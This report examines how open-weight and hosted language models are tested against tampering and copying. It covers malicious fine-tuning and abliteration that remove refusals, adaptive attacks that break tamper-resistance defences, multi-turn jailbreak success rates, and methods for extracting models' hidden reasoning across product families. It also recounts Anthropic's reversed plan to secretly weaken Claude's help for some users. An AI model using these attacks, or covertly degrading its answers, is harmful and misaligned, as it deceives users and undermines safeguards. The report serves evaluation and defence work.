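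Che and colleagues also found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the best unlearning methods. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after the training program processes a small batch of examples. A model can't learn a field of biology in 16 steps, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. By measuring how much training an attack needs, testers can distinguish a model with suppressed knowledge from one that never had it.

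For gpt-oss, OpenAI staff did the malicious fine-tuning, and SecureBio helped measure the results. If an outside team had independently fine-tuned a second copy, comparing the results would have shown how much they depended on OpenAI's choices. The outside team could have used the kind of interface that Charnock and colleagues suggest, without taking the weights away. Services such as Tinker already let customers fine-tune models this way, although testers would also need to edit weights directly to try abliteration.

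### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model turns out to be too dangerous after fine-tuning, the developer can train another without the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this on models with about 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered text. It measured dangerous knowledge with about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on subjects a person would need to understand before making a biological weapon. The questions themselves aren't dangerous, so the test is only a proxy.

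The filtered models did little better than random guessing on these questions, and their general knowledge of biology was almost unaffected. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards of that type had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

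The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a prompt or a search tool supplied it. In OpenAI's study, the browser and the removal of refusals were the two main reasons gpt-oss improved at biology. Filtering would therefore help least against an attacker who connects the model to a browser, as OpenAI's testers did. It also suits biology better than hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill that a developer wouldn't want to remove.

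OpenAI's evidence on filtering was less encouraging. The company roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien finds this hard to reconcile with his own positive results and similar results from Anthropic, and calls for more public research.

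The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. If 100 documents explain a technique, halving the data leaves 50, which may be enough for a large model to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all such documents. They also compared models that differed mainly in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini could differ in many other ways that affect biology scores. The OpenAI result is a good reason to doubt partial filtering, but only weak evidence against thorough filtering.

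One reader of O'Brien's post objected that a truly intelligent model that knew ordinary chemistry and biology should be able to work out the dangerous parts for itself. Experiments on 7-billion-parameter models can't rule this out, so O'Brien wants to study how the effect of filtering changes as models grow.

Filters also remove useful material. If a textbook has one dangerous page, a filter that works on whole documents must keep or remove the entire book. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead, and report that this works at scale even when the labels that mark dangerous text contain mistakes. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. It has also shown that a developer can confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights and then remove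 that part. The developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to vetted users, but would have to plan for this before training. If a company discovers a problem just before release, it would have to train the model again to fix it by filtering, which may cost more than all its tests.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make an existing model harder to corrupt. In the usual method, the training program copies the model, runs a simulated fine-tuning attack on the copy and measures how harmful the copy becomes. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective. The program repeats this with many attacks and trains on ordinary tasks in between so that the model stays useful.

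The developers of a well-known safeguard called TAR tested it against 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed that modest changes to an attack could defeat safeguards that had looked durable in their developers' own tests. They warned that even careful evaluations could easily mislead people about how long a safeguard would last.

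Zloczower and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 recent defences against malicious fine-tuning and found that developers had mostly tested them against fixed attacks that didn't take the defence into account. The defences used different methods, but all of them obscured or misdirected the path to harmful behaviour and left the behaviour itself in place. For example, fine-tuning follows the gradient, so a defence might make the gradient very small or point it in an unhelpful direction. An attacker who knows this can take larger steps or start from a different point. Zloczower and colleagues built an adaptive attack that broke defences of every type they had identified.

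*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* attributes the weakness of these defences to their developers' mistaken assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. Ordinary training has already taught models a lot of harmful knowledge, so the attacker may only need to bring it out with a jailbreak or abliteration.

Researchers continue to propose stronger defences. In *AntiDote*, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal train a model against an attacker with full access to its weights. Given the record of earlier defences, a developer shouldn't rely on such a method until it has withstood an attack that an independent team designed specifically to beat it.

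A safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. If it raised the cost of corrupting a model from $50 to $5,000, many hobbyists would give up, though it would hardly deter the attacker OpenAI had in mind, who has more than a million dollars to spend. Current methods often fail to raise the cost even that much, since the UK AI Security Institute says that training on dozens of examples can undo them in minutes.

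### Releasing a smaller model, or waiting

A developer that has trained a model in several sizes could publish only a smaller one. Whether this reduces the danger depends on the skill involved. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) compares the company's two models.

| | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 975 billion | 276 billion |
| Command-line computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.8% | 64.7% |
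| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9% | 20.6% |
| Advanced chips needed for the most compressed version | 4 | 1 |

Inkling-Small came out two weeks later, after its own safety tests. It has far less factual knowledge than the larger model but is slightly better at computer tasks and science. A smaller model might therefore be safer where an attacker needs rare knowledge, as in some areas of biology. In cybersecurity it might be no safer, and four times as many people could run it on the same total number of chips if each used a quarter as many. Because size can affect each risk differently, developers have to test each size separately.

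If a model fails the tests for publication, the developer can still use the stages that Thinking Machines proposes for opening a model gradually, and offer it as a hosted service with or without fine-tuning. CFG similarly recommends sharing more capable models under suitable conditions and restricting access where there is a credible threat of misuse. A provider that allows fine-tuning needs to detect customers who are removing safeguards. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning with auditing agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses an AI agent to inspect the customer's training data, among other evidence, and shows that the agent can catch harmful fine-tuning before anyone uses the altered model.

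If a problem emerges only after publication, the developer can slow the model's spread by taking down the official download, and can release a safer replacement that may make the old model obsolete, but existing copies will remain.

The remaining option is to keep the weights private and test the model again later. If the developer's only standard is marginal risk, a model that fails in January may pass in June only because a rival has published something just as dangerous. The developer also has to measure the defences to know whether the world has become better prepared.

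### What happened after gpt-oss came out

OpenAI's testers realistically assumed that people would remove refusals from open models. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss, *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) introduced versions of popular open-weight models that answer every request. These were meant for safety research, because leading companies used such models internally for red-teaming and outside researchers had no equivalent. Cisco's team got harmful answers from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of gpt-oss, without changing its weights.

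People also used gpt-oss in ways that OpenAI's study hadn't covered. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to write test questions in 62 military categories, including drone swarms, and to filter out questions about illegal activity. According to the US agencies' advisory on distillation, Moonshot trained on the outputs of gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had measured what an attacker could make gpt-oss do, but not how useful it would be for training other models.

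These cases don't test the study's main prediction, that gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do in biology and cybersecurity. A lack of reported serious attacks using gpt-oss would be weak evidence for that prediction, because people can run downloaded weights without anyone else seeing what they do.

The study's design left some dangers untested. Wallace and colleagues applied malicious fine-tuning only to the larger of the two models. They measured answers to biology questions, not whether the model would help novices succeed in a laboratory. They also didn't examine how the model might help terrorists with anything other than biological weapons or hacking. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a later benchmark that compares open and closed models on this subject, and calls the results of its first trial poor.

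The Center argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that its willingness to cooperate is the most important factor within that limit. For open weights, the second claim is true only of people who use the original version. A terrorist who lacks the skill to remove a model's refusals can download a copy from someone who has already removed them. Developers of open models therefore need to measure what their models could contribute to terrorism without refusals, as OpenAI did for biology.

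Wallace and colleagues expected their reassuring result to hold only for a limited time. They warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level, and safe releases would then require new methods, such as better ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. Researchers have since tested defences of that kind, which have mostly failed.

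Researchers can still check the central prediction, because the weights of gpt-oss haven't changed. A team with access to the original tests could repeat the malicious fine-tuning with the methods, data and tools of late 2026. If the model scored only a few points higher than in 2025, developers would have some reason to believe that a good test before release can account for a year of progress by attackers. If it scored far above o3, they would know roughly how much margin to leave next time.

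## How hosted models are tested for extraction

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to find out how much outsiders can learn by using its service. That amount can change whenever it adds a feature or a model.

### A procedure in four steps

Companies and researchers have documented several tests for extraction, mostly separately. The procedure below combines those tests, and no single company follows it as a standard.

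Testers start by listing every channel through which information leaves the service.

| Channel | What a copier might get | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, including grades for other models' work | Training examples and judgements | Train a student on them |
| Reasoning summaries | An outline of the model's approach | Train a student on them, and check whether they repeat hidden text |
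| Records of tool use | Examples of how the model carries out long tasks | Train a student on them |
| Token probabilities and the settings that affect them | The model's width or last layer | Run the rank test with every available setting |
| Hidden reasoning | Detailed working, including mistakes and corrections | Have attackers try to recover it |
| Response times | A rough idea of the model's size | Compare outside estimates with the true size |

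Testers also have to try channels in combination, because OpenAI's log probabilities and logit bias revealed far more together than separately. A service with ten channels has 45 pairs, which is few enough to check.

The second step is to train students on what the channels reveal and measure how much each improves. OpenAI did this in its study of cyber skills, using visible material and exact reasoning traces. In this invented example, every student also gets the same reinforcement learning, since a serious copier would use reinforcement learning too.

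| What the student learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 40 |
| Answers | 52 |
| Answers and summaries | 55 |
| Answers, summaries and tool records | 61 |
| All of these and exact reasoning traces | 64 |

Tool records add 6 points here, while exact traces add only 3. This company might prevent more copying by limiting tool records than by perfectly protecting its hidden reasoning. The channels overlap, so testers should also try leaving out one channel at a time.

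In the third step, attackers try to recover hidden text. Output that looks like the model's hidden reasoning may be plausible but made up. The developer can judge whether an attack succeeded better than an outsider can, because it can compare the output with the real text. The testers must also decide how close a match counts as a success. If they count only word-for-word copies, they may miss an important leak, because Javaheri and colleagues found that an approximate reasoning trace can be enough to train a good student model.

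Finally, testers use the students to attack the teacher. They search for jailbreaks with a student's gradients and try them on the hosted service with its filters on. They should do the same with a comparison model that never learned from the teacher. If jailbreaks found with the comparison model succeed 4% of the time and those found with the student succeed 10% of the time, distillation has added 6 percentage points. Repeating this for each student shows whether a channel that barely raises a student's benchmark scores still gives attackers a better surrogate.

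### OpenAI's test of hidden reasoning

On 20 November 2026 OpenAI published results from a test in which automated attackers tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning. The attackers had only black-box access, and the results combine data from six attacker models, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The attackers sought the model's reasoning about an earlier request in one setting and about the current request in the other.

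| Reasoning the attackers sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The success rate fell by a factor of 270 in the first setting and about 25 in the second. Reasoning from earlier requests used to be the easier target, but now reasoning about the current request is easier.

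A low success rate can still give a persistent copier a useful amount of data. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests on the two busiest days of the July campaign. Suppose a similar campaign sent that many requests, each a separate attempt that succeeds at the rates in the table.

| Reasoning sought | Traces recovered at the old rate | Traces recovered at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 8,640 | 32 |
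| From the current request | 3,664 | 144 |

Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a student model with 1,000 well-chosen traces. At the old rates, the July campaign would have collected more than that in two days. At the better of the two new rates, it would need about two weeks at the same pace, giving the provider much more time to find and close the accounts. These figures are only rough estimates, because the campaign's real success rate is unknown and one attempt in OpenAI's test may have taken several requests.

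One attacker could also have succeeded much more often than the averages suggest. If the six attackers made equal numbers of attempts and five always failed, an average of 0.9% would mean that the sixth succeeded 5.4% of the time. A real copier would use the best attacker it could find, so the highest rate matters more than the average.

For the newer version, OpenAI trained the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, added classifiers that check requests and replies, and restricted the reuse of hidden reasoning across sessions, models and organisations. The comparison shows how well these protections work together but not how much each contributes. OpenAI could measure that by repeating the test with one protection switched off at a time. If the classifiers turned out to block most of the extraction, for example, the company would need to be careful about relaxing them for trusted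 customers.

OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and nobody has independently replicated it. The company has a commercial interest in a good result, though it also published an unfavorable figure of 54% for a model it had already released. An outside team with the same access could check the new figures without seeing the weights. OpenAI could also run a harsher test than any customer could, by using the model's gradients to search for prompts that reveal its reasoning. The black-box result would be much more convincing if that search also failed.

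### Why the attackers have to adapt

Suppose a developer tests its model with 1,000 known extraction prompts, trains it to refuse them and then repeats the test. The prompts' success rate might fall to zero even if attackers could still get the same text by rewording their requests. The title of a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, describes this problem. The developer has to choose its defence first, and attackers can then study how the service responds and change their approach. Many defences against malicious fine-tuning looked strong until researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

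In an adaptive test, the attacker, which can itself be a language model, uses each reply to plan its next attempt. Automation makes it practical to repeat this thousands of times.

Jailbreak experiments show that persistence can matter a lot. Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-message attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

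| Model | Success with single prompts | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted the longer attacks better than any other model, despite doing relatively badly against single prompts. Testers therefore have to run the longer attacks to measure a model's resistance to persistent attackers, because they can't estimate it by multiplying the model's single-prompt score by a standard factor.

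A model's settings can also affect test results. With reasoning off, 88% of the longer attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and turning reasoning on lowered the rate by more than 40 percentage points. These attacks sought harmful answers rather than hidden text, so the rates don't predict how often extraction would succeed. But a developer that tested for extraction in only one mode could similarly misjudge the risk in the other.

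Automated attackers also have limits, because six language models trained on much the same text may all miss the same attack. People outside OpenAI found some of the most important leaks of 2026, which is a good reason to pay outside researchers for reports and to include human experts in the tests.

### What tests of single models can miss

Researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and published their findings in August 2026, after the providers had blocked the method. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI later confirmed the weakness.

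The weakness involved more than one model from the same provider, so a tester who attacked only the strongest model could have found that it kept its reasoning hidden and missed the leak. Providers often keep older and cheaper models available because customers have built software around them. If those models can handle information from the newest one, an attacker could expose its reasoning through the weakest of them.

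OpenAI responded by strengthening its protections across users, workspaces, organisations and model families. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's older, less protected models can no longer read the hidden reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The service also ties that reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if someone changes the earlier messages.

Testers need to cover the whole product family in the same way. Suppose a company offers five models, each through the company's app, its programming interface and a partner's cloud service. That makes 15 combinations of model and service. Reasoning produced in any one might leak through any of the other 14, so there are 210 routes to check. Automated attackers can try them all, but a small human team would have to start with the most likely routes, such as those involving an old model or shared stored data.

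Models hosted by partners are easy to overlook because another company runs the service. After the July campaign, OpenAI's next step was to give these models the same protections as its own products. Until a provider has done this, a good test result on its own interface may be a poor guide to what a copier can get through a partner.

The company also has to repeat the tests when it adds a feature. The gap that Xint found involved a feature for shortening long conversations, and OpenAI closed it more than two months after the other researchers published their paper. Closing a known route is necessary, but it doesn't show that a new model is safe. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after providers had closed the route in that paper, and OpenAI's attackers still recovered the model's earlier reasoning in more than half of their attempts.

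### Making answers harder to learn from

Even if a model's reasoning stays hidden, someone can train a copy on its answers. Some researchers want to change those answers so that they remain useful to customers but work less well as training data.

Savani and colleagues introduced one such method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. The provider keeps a small stand-in for the copier's student, along with some test questions. Before the teacher chooses each token, a program estimates how learning from each possible token would affect the stand-in's results on those questions. It then raises the logits of the tokens that would do the most damage:

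new logit = z + λΔ

Here z is the original logit, Δ is the estimated harm to the student and λ is the strength of the defence. For "The kettle is", the logits of "boiling", "empty" and "broken" were 5, 3 and 1. Suppose the estimated harm is −1 for "boiling", 1 for "empty" and 0 for "broken".

| Strength, λ | "boiling" | "empty" | "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 71.5% | 26.3% | 2.2% |
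| 1 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| 1.5 | 26.3% | 71.5% | 2.2% |

A mild defence has little effect on either the copier or the customer. At a strength of 1.5, the copier's student model usually learns the wrong word, but the customer usually sees the wrong word too.

Ullah and Khojasteh measured this tradeoff for image classifiers. They treat it as breaking even when the teacher loses one point of accuracy for every point the student loses, because a provider could get the same result by offering a worse model. The original method did worse than break-even. At one strength on CIFAR-100, it lowered the student's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and the teacher's by 12.2. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories, the student lost 9.6 points and the teacher lost 11.3.

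The problem arose because the classifiers were more confident about some images than others. For most images, the top answer was so far ahead that a mild change to the probabilities had no effect, but for a minority, two answers were almost level and the same change made the teacher wrong. Ullah and Khojasteh's own version, ADS-C, calculates a separate limit for each image, so that the defence is as strong as possible without changing the top answer.

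| Image set | Accuracy the student lost under ADS-C | Accuracy the teacher would lose if the original method did equal damage |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 17.4 points | 27.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.6 points | 32.9 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 13.3 points | 22.2 points |

Keeping the top answer unchanged protects the teacher's accuracy when the teacher is a classifier, because its users read the top answer. It wouldn't protect chatbot users, because a chatbot usually picks its next token at random according to the probabilities. In the kettle example, a strength just below 1 keeps "boiling" on top, but the chatbot would write "empty" almost half the time. A provider could make the chatbot always choose the top token, but its answers would be less varied, and the altered probabilities wouldn't harm a copy trained on those tokens.

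Savani and colleagues designed the original method for language models' reasoning traces. Customers might accept some damage to the traces if the final answer stayed good. But users who use the traces to supervise a model would be reading text that the provider had deliberately made less reliable.

Another approach is to train simulated copiers while building the defence. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first trains a clone to imitate the defended model. It then trains the defended model to stay accurate while making the clone's imitation worse, and repeats the two steps. To simulate a copier's queries, it crops, flips and recolours training images. Unlike many earlier defences, it doesn't assume that copiers will send unusual inputs, which is sensible because a copier can easily collect ordinary ones. The method still depends on the simulated clone behaving like a real copier's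 model.

Tests of all these defences also need to include the reinforcement learning that a serious copier would add after distillation.

### Making extra accounts less useful

Copiers often spread their requests over many accounts so that each account looks like an ordinary customer's. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence, LADS, that makes the extra accounts less useful without changing the probability of any answer.

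A language model uses random numbers to choose among possible tokens. Normally, each request gets new ones. Under LADS, the provider groups requests by meaning and bases the random numbers on the group and on how many requests from that group the account has already sent. A customer with one account gets new random numbers each time, so the answers vary as usual. But if 100 accounts each send the same question for the first time, they all get the same answer.

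Diao and colleagues analyse the effect using the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a student model does on new examples than on its training data. If a copier sends T requests from each of K accounts, the upper limit on this gap normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of LADS, where there are no prompts and only the number of requests matters, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A copier who sends 1,000 requests from each of 100 accounts then collects 100,000 answers but only 1,000 different ones, and the limit on the gap is ten times as large as it would be without the defence.

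In the realistic version, the effect also depends on how varied the copier's questions are. Diao and colleagues used a large Qwen model to train three smaller models in mathematics and programming. The smaller models did worse when LADS controlled the large model's random numbers. They found a similar effect with image generators and 50 accounts.

A copier could probably avoid much of the damage by giving each account different questions, because unrelated questions don't share random numbers. But it would then lose the benefit of asking many times about one narrow skill and keeping the best answers. It could also send more requests from each account, though that would make the accounts easier to detect.

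Honest users would be somewhat affected too. If 30 pupils each asked for a story with the same prompt, they could all receive the same story, which a teacher reading all 30 would notice even though no pupil would from their own copy. Diao and colleagues' guarantee covers what a single account receives, which is reasonable for most customers but not for groups who compare or combine their answers.

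Watermarks can help a model's owner detect copying, but they don't prevent it. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that if a model's text contains a hidden statistical pattern, a student model trained on that text picks up traces of the pattern. Diao and colleagues explain that the owner can detect these traces even if the watermarked text was a small part of the training data. Most watermarks slightly change what the model writes, but they could provide the kind of evidence that has been missing from the disputes over Chinese models.

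### What Claude Fable 5 does when it suspects copying

The US agencies that accused Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026 recommend giving suspected copiers altered responses that look normal but are less useful for training. Anthropic had learned in June that customers might object strongly to this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes classifiers that check for distillation attempts, among other things. When a classifier is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release) answers instead, and the app tells the user. The main programming interface blocks the request by default and returns a category that explains why. Developers can choose to have the older model answer automatically, and the reply then shows that it did. Some other Claude interfaces always switch to the older model and record the switch.

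Fable 5 doesn't secretly give worse answers to people it suspects of distillation. Confusion arose because Anthropic did plan hidden measures against a different activity, using Claude to help develop other advanced models. The original system card said these measures would weaken Claude's help without the user's knowledge. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card contrasted them with the visible measures against distillation.

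Critics objected at once. Nathan Lambert called a model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Others worried that academics would be unable to measure the model's abilities properly. Anthropic reversed the decision a day after the release. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company told Wired it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Under the revised system card, those requests receive the same visible treatment as the others.

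The critics' case is stronger because classifiers make mistakes and most customers are honest. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a copying attempt, and a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 95 from copiers and about 1,000 from honest users, so more than 90% of the altered answers would go to honest users. Their share would be lower during a large copying campaign, but the provider would still mislead some of them.

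Such mistakes do happen. A journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the older model, probably because of Fable 5's biology classifier. He could report the mistake because the switch was visible. A user who silently received a worse answer might rely on it and would have no reason to complain, so the provider would find it harder to discover its classifier's mistakes.

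Altered answers could also reach people who have never used the provider's service. If Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic says, any errors Anthropic put into the replies could have reached those customers.

A real argument for secrecy is that an adaptive attacker learns from every refusal. Naming the category that blocked a request helps an honest developer correct the problem, but it also helps a copier find wording that gets through. Secretly altering the answers gives the copier less information and may make it waste money on bad training data. But a copier can detect altered answers by including questions whose answers it already knows, and people who don't suspect anything are the most likely to be fooled.

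Visible blocking is the better default for ordinary customers. Altered responses are easier to defend if a provider uses them only on accounts it has already linked to copying by other evidence, and says publicly that it does so. Even then, the provider should check whether the account's owner is passing the answers on to someone else.

Outsiders also need to know how well the classifiers work. The Anthropic system card describes tests of the cyber safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute, bug bounty participants and Anthropic's own red team, but it has no comparable section for distillation. Anthropic says it "prioritized robustness and coverage" to launch sooner and would improve precision later, so users should have expected false alarms.

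### Measuring defences against real copiers

A provider can also judge its defences by measuring how much data copiers collect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the hidden reasoning that copiers extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100 after Anthropic introduced new classifiers. A 10- to 100-fold fall is the same as a 90% to 99% reduction, so the two claims may describe the same measurement.

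A 90% reduction in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would leave 1.6 million. A 99% reduction would leave 160,000, which is still slightly more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

These figures also cover only the copying that Anthropic detects. Suppose copiers used to collect 120 units of data, of which Anthropic detected 100. After the new defences, it detects 5, but copiers who have learned to hide better collect another 40 unnoticed. The measured reduction would be 95%, but the total would have fallen from 120 units to 45, a reduction of only about 63%.

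Anthropic could estimate the unseen part by running a copying campaign against itself. A team would collect answers through many accounts, without warning the staff who look for copiers, and record how many it collected before they noticed. IBTimes UK says that Anthropic often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. In two hours, 5,000 accounts each sending one request a minute could collect 600,000 answers. The provider therefore needs to limit how much new accounts can collect as well as how long they last.

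Copiers can also switch to another company's model. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences, and that its sources considered OpenAI's protections looser. The report depends largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published records that would confirm it, as IBTimes UK points out. OpenAI later found that attackers could often extract reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, which makes the account more plausible but doesn't show who did so or what they trained.

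If the report is right, some of the copying that Anthropic stopped moved to OpenAI. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI now tells other providers about signs of copying campaigns. If the companies combined their counts of copying, they could see whether a defence had reduced it or only moved it to another provider.

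## Whether developers have enough reason to test

Most developers that publish weights have not reported the tests that such a release calls for. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that current practices mostly suit closed models and don't account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4, to correct this. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

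This doesn't mean that 36 dangerous models reached the public. Some were probably too weak to justify an expensive test, and outside reviewers can't count tests that a company kept private.

The record is also poor among the most capable open models, where testing matters most. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of tampering, such as fine-tuning or pruning (deleting parts of the network). Gpt-oss is the paper's only example of a model whose developer reported testing malicious fine-tuning before release, so it is a likely candidate for the one family that met all four of RAND's approaches. Thinking Machines released Inkling, with its own fine-tuning study, too late for the RAND review.

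### Who pays for copying and who pays for misuse

CNAS argues that American developers have strong incentives to stop adversarial distillation, in which a competitor copies a model by training on its answers, because helping a competitor costs them more than they earn from the copier's requests. If a copier paid $4 million for answers and the resulting model took 0.1% of the provider's $20 billion in annual sales, the provider would lose $20 million a year, five times what the copier paid.

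These companies behave as the argument predicts. OpenAI tests its models with automated attackers, and Anthropic measures how much data copiers collect. The Straits Times reported in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* that by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also begun sharing information about copying. Competitors rarely share information like this unless each has a lot to lose.

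Cloud companies host many of the same models that developers offer themselves, but have less to lose if one is copied. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out models from many developers, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so CNAS reasons that their business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead. They see the requests that copiers send through their services, while the model's developer may see little or nothing. Privacy promises, as well as weaker incentives, could explain weaker defences. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with model developers, which limits what it can do about copying even if it wants to help.

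A developer that publishes weights has different incentives because it has no secret to protect. Like the developer in the earlier example that bore only a fifth of the losses, it may save money by skipping a worthwhile test.

But OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested before they published, so self-interest can't always work against testing. Both also sell services, and they could lose customers or face tighter regulation after a disaster involving their open models. Employees who worry about misuse may also have influenced the decision to test.

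Companies with reputations to protect don't always use strong safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records that Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 1 were released without safeguards that resist tampering. This is weak evidence about testing, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still leave out safeguards that attackers would soon defeat.

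Some developers seem to have made little effort even on ordinary refusals. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

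### Release dates

Developers compete to release models first, and a test can delay a release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed models achieved earlier. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Moonshot had added four weeks of testing just before release, the gap would have grown by about 30%. A rival may also release a better model during a month's delay.

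However, companies delay publication when they have a commercial reason. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that companies now generally wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business decisions. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1.

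A developer could test during such a delay without postponing the release further. It could also begin malicious fine-tuning on a near-final version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Competition therefore explains why developers resist long tests at the last moment, but not why so many report no tampering tests at all.

### The cost of expert testing

The *Science Policy Forum Paper* from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, notes that testing uses computing power and staff time and can disrupt a company's deployment plans. A small developer might not be able to afford a study like the one OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

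Simple tampering tests are much cheaper. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against models that resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. *TamperBench*, a free toolkit presented by FAR.AI, needs little extra code, and its creators have used it to test 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering.

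Whether an attack succeeds can depend on settings such as the size of the training steps, so testers have to try many settings. If each run costs $50 and a developer tries nine attacks with 40 settings each, the total is $18,000. Testing a very large model would cost considerably more, but a company that can afford to train one can usually afford to test it too.

Cost is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of deep studies like OpenAI's, but not for the lack of basic tests. A lack of money may still discourage testing by developers that earn little from their models. @IT reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, thinks open models are expensive to develop and often have no clear way to make money.

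Developers also lack an agreed test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes current tampering tests as a patchwork that is hard to compare or trust, and warns that weak tests encourage companies to add superficial safeguards just to pass. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release. Without such standards, a careful company can't show customers that it tested its models better than a rival did, so it gains less from testing well.

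### The risks of writing down a bad result

A company that finds a danger, records it and publishes the model anyway may look worse in court than one that never checked. A detailed report could also show attackers which methods work. Both are plausible reasons to avoid testing, but there is little evidence of how often they influence decisions, because a company that avoided tests for fear of lawsuits probably wouldn't say so in writing.

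OpenAI's study shows that a developer can describe its methods in detail when the result is reassuring. Developers may never publish worrying results, and if they publish only good ones, the public record will make open models look safer than they are.

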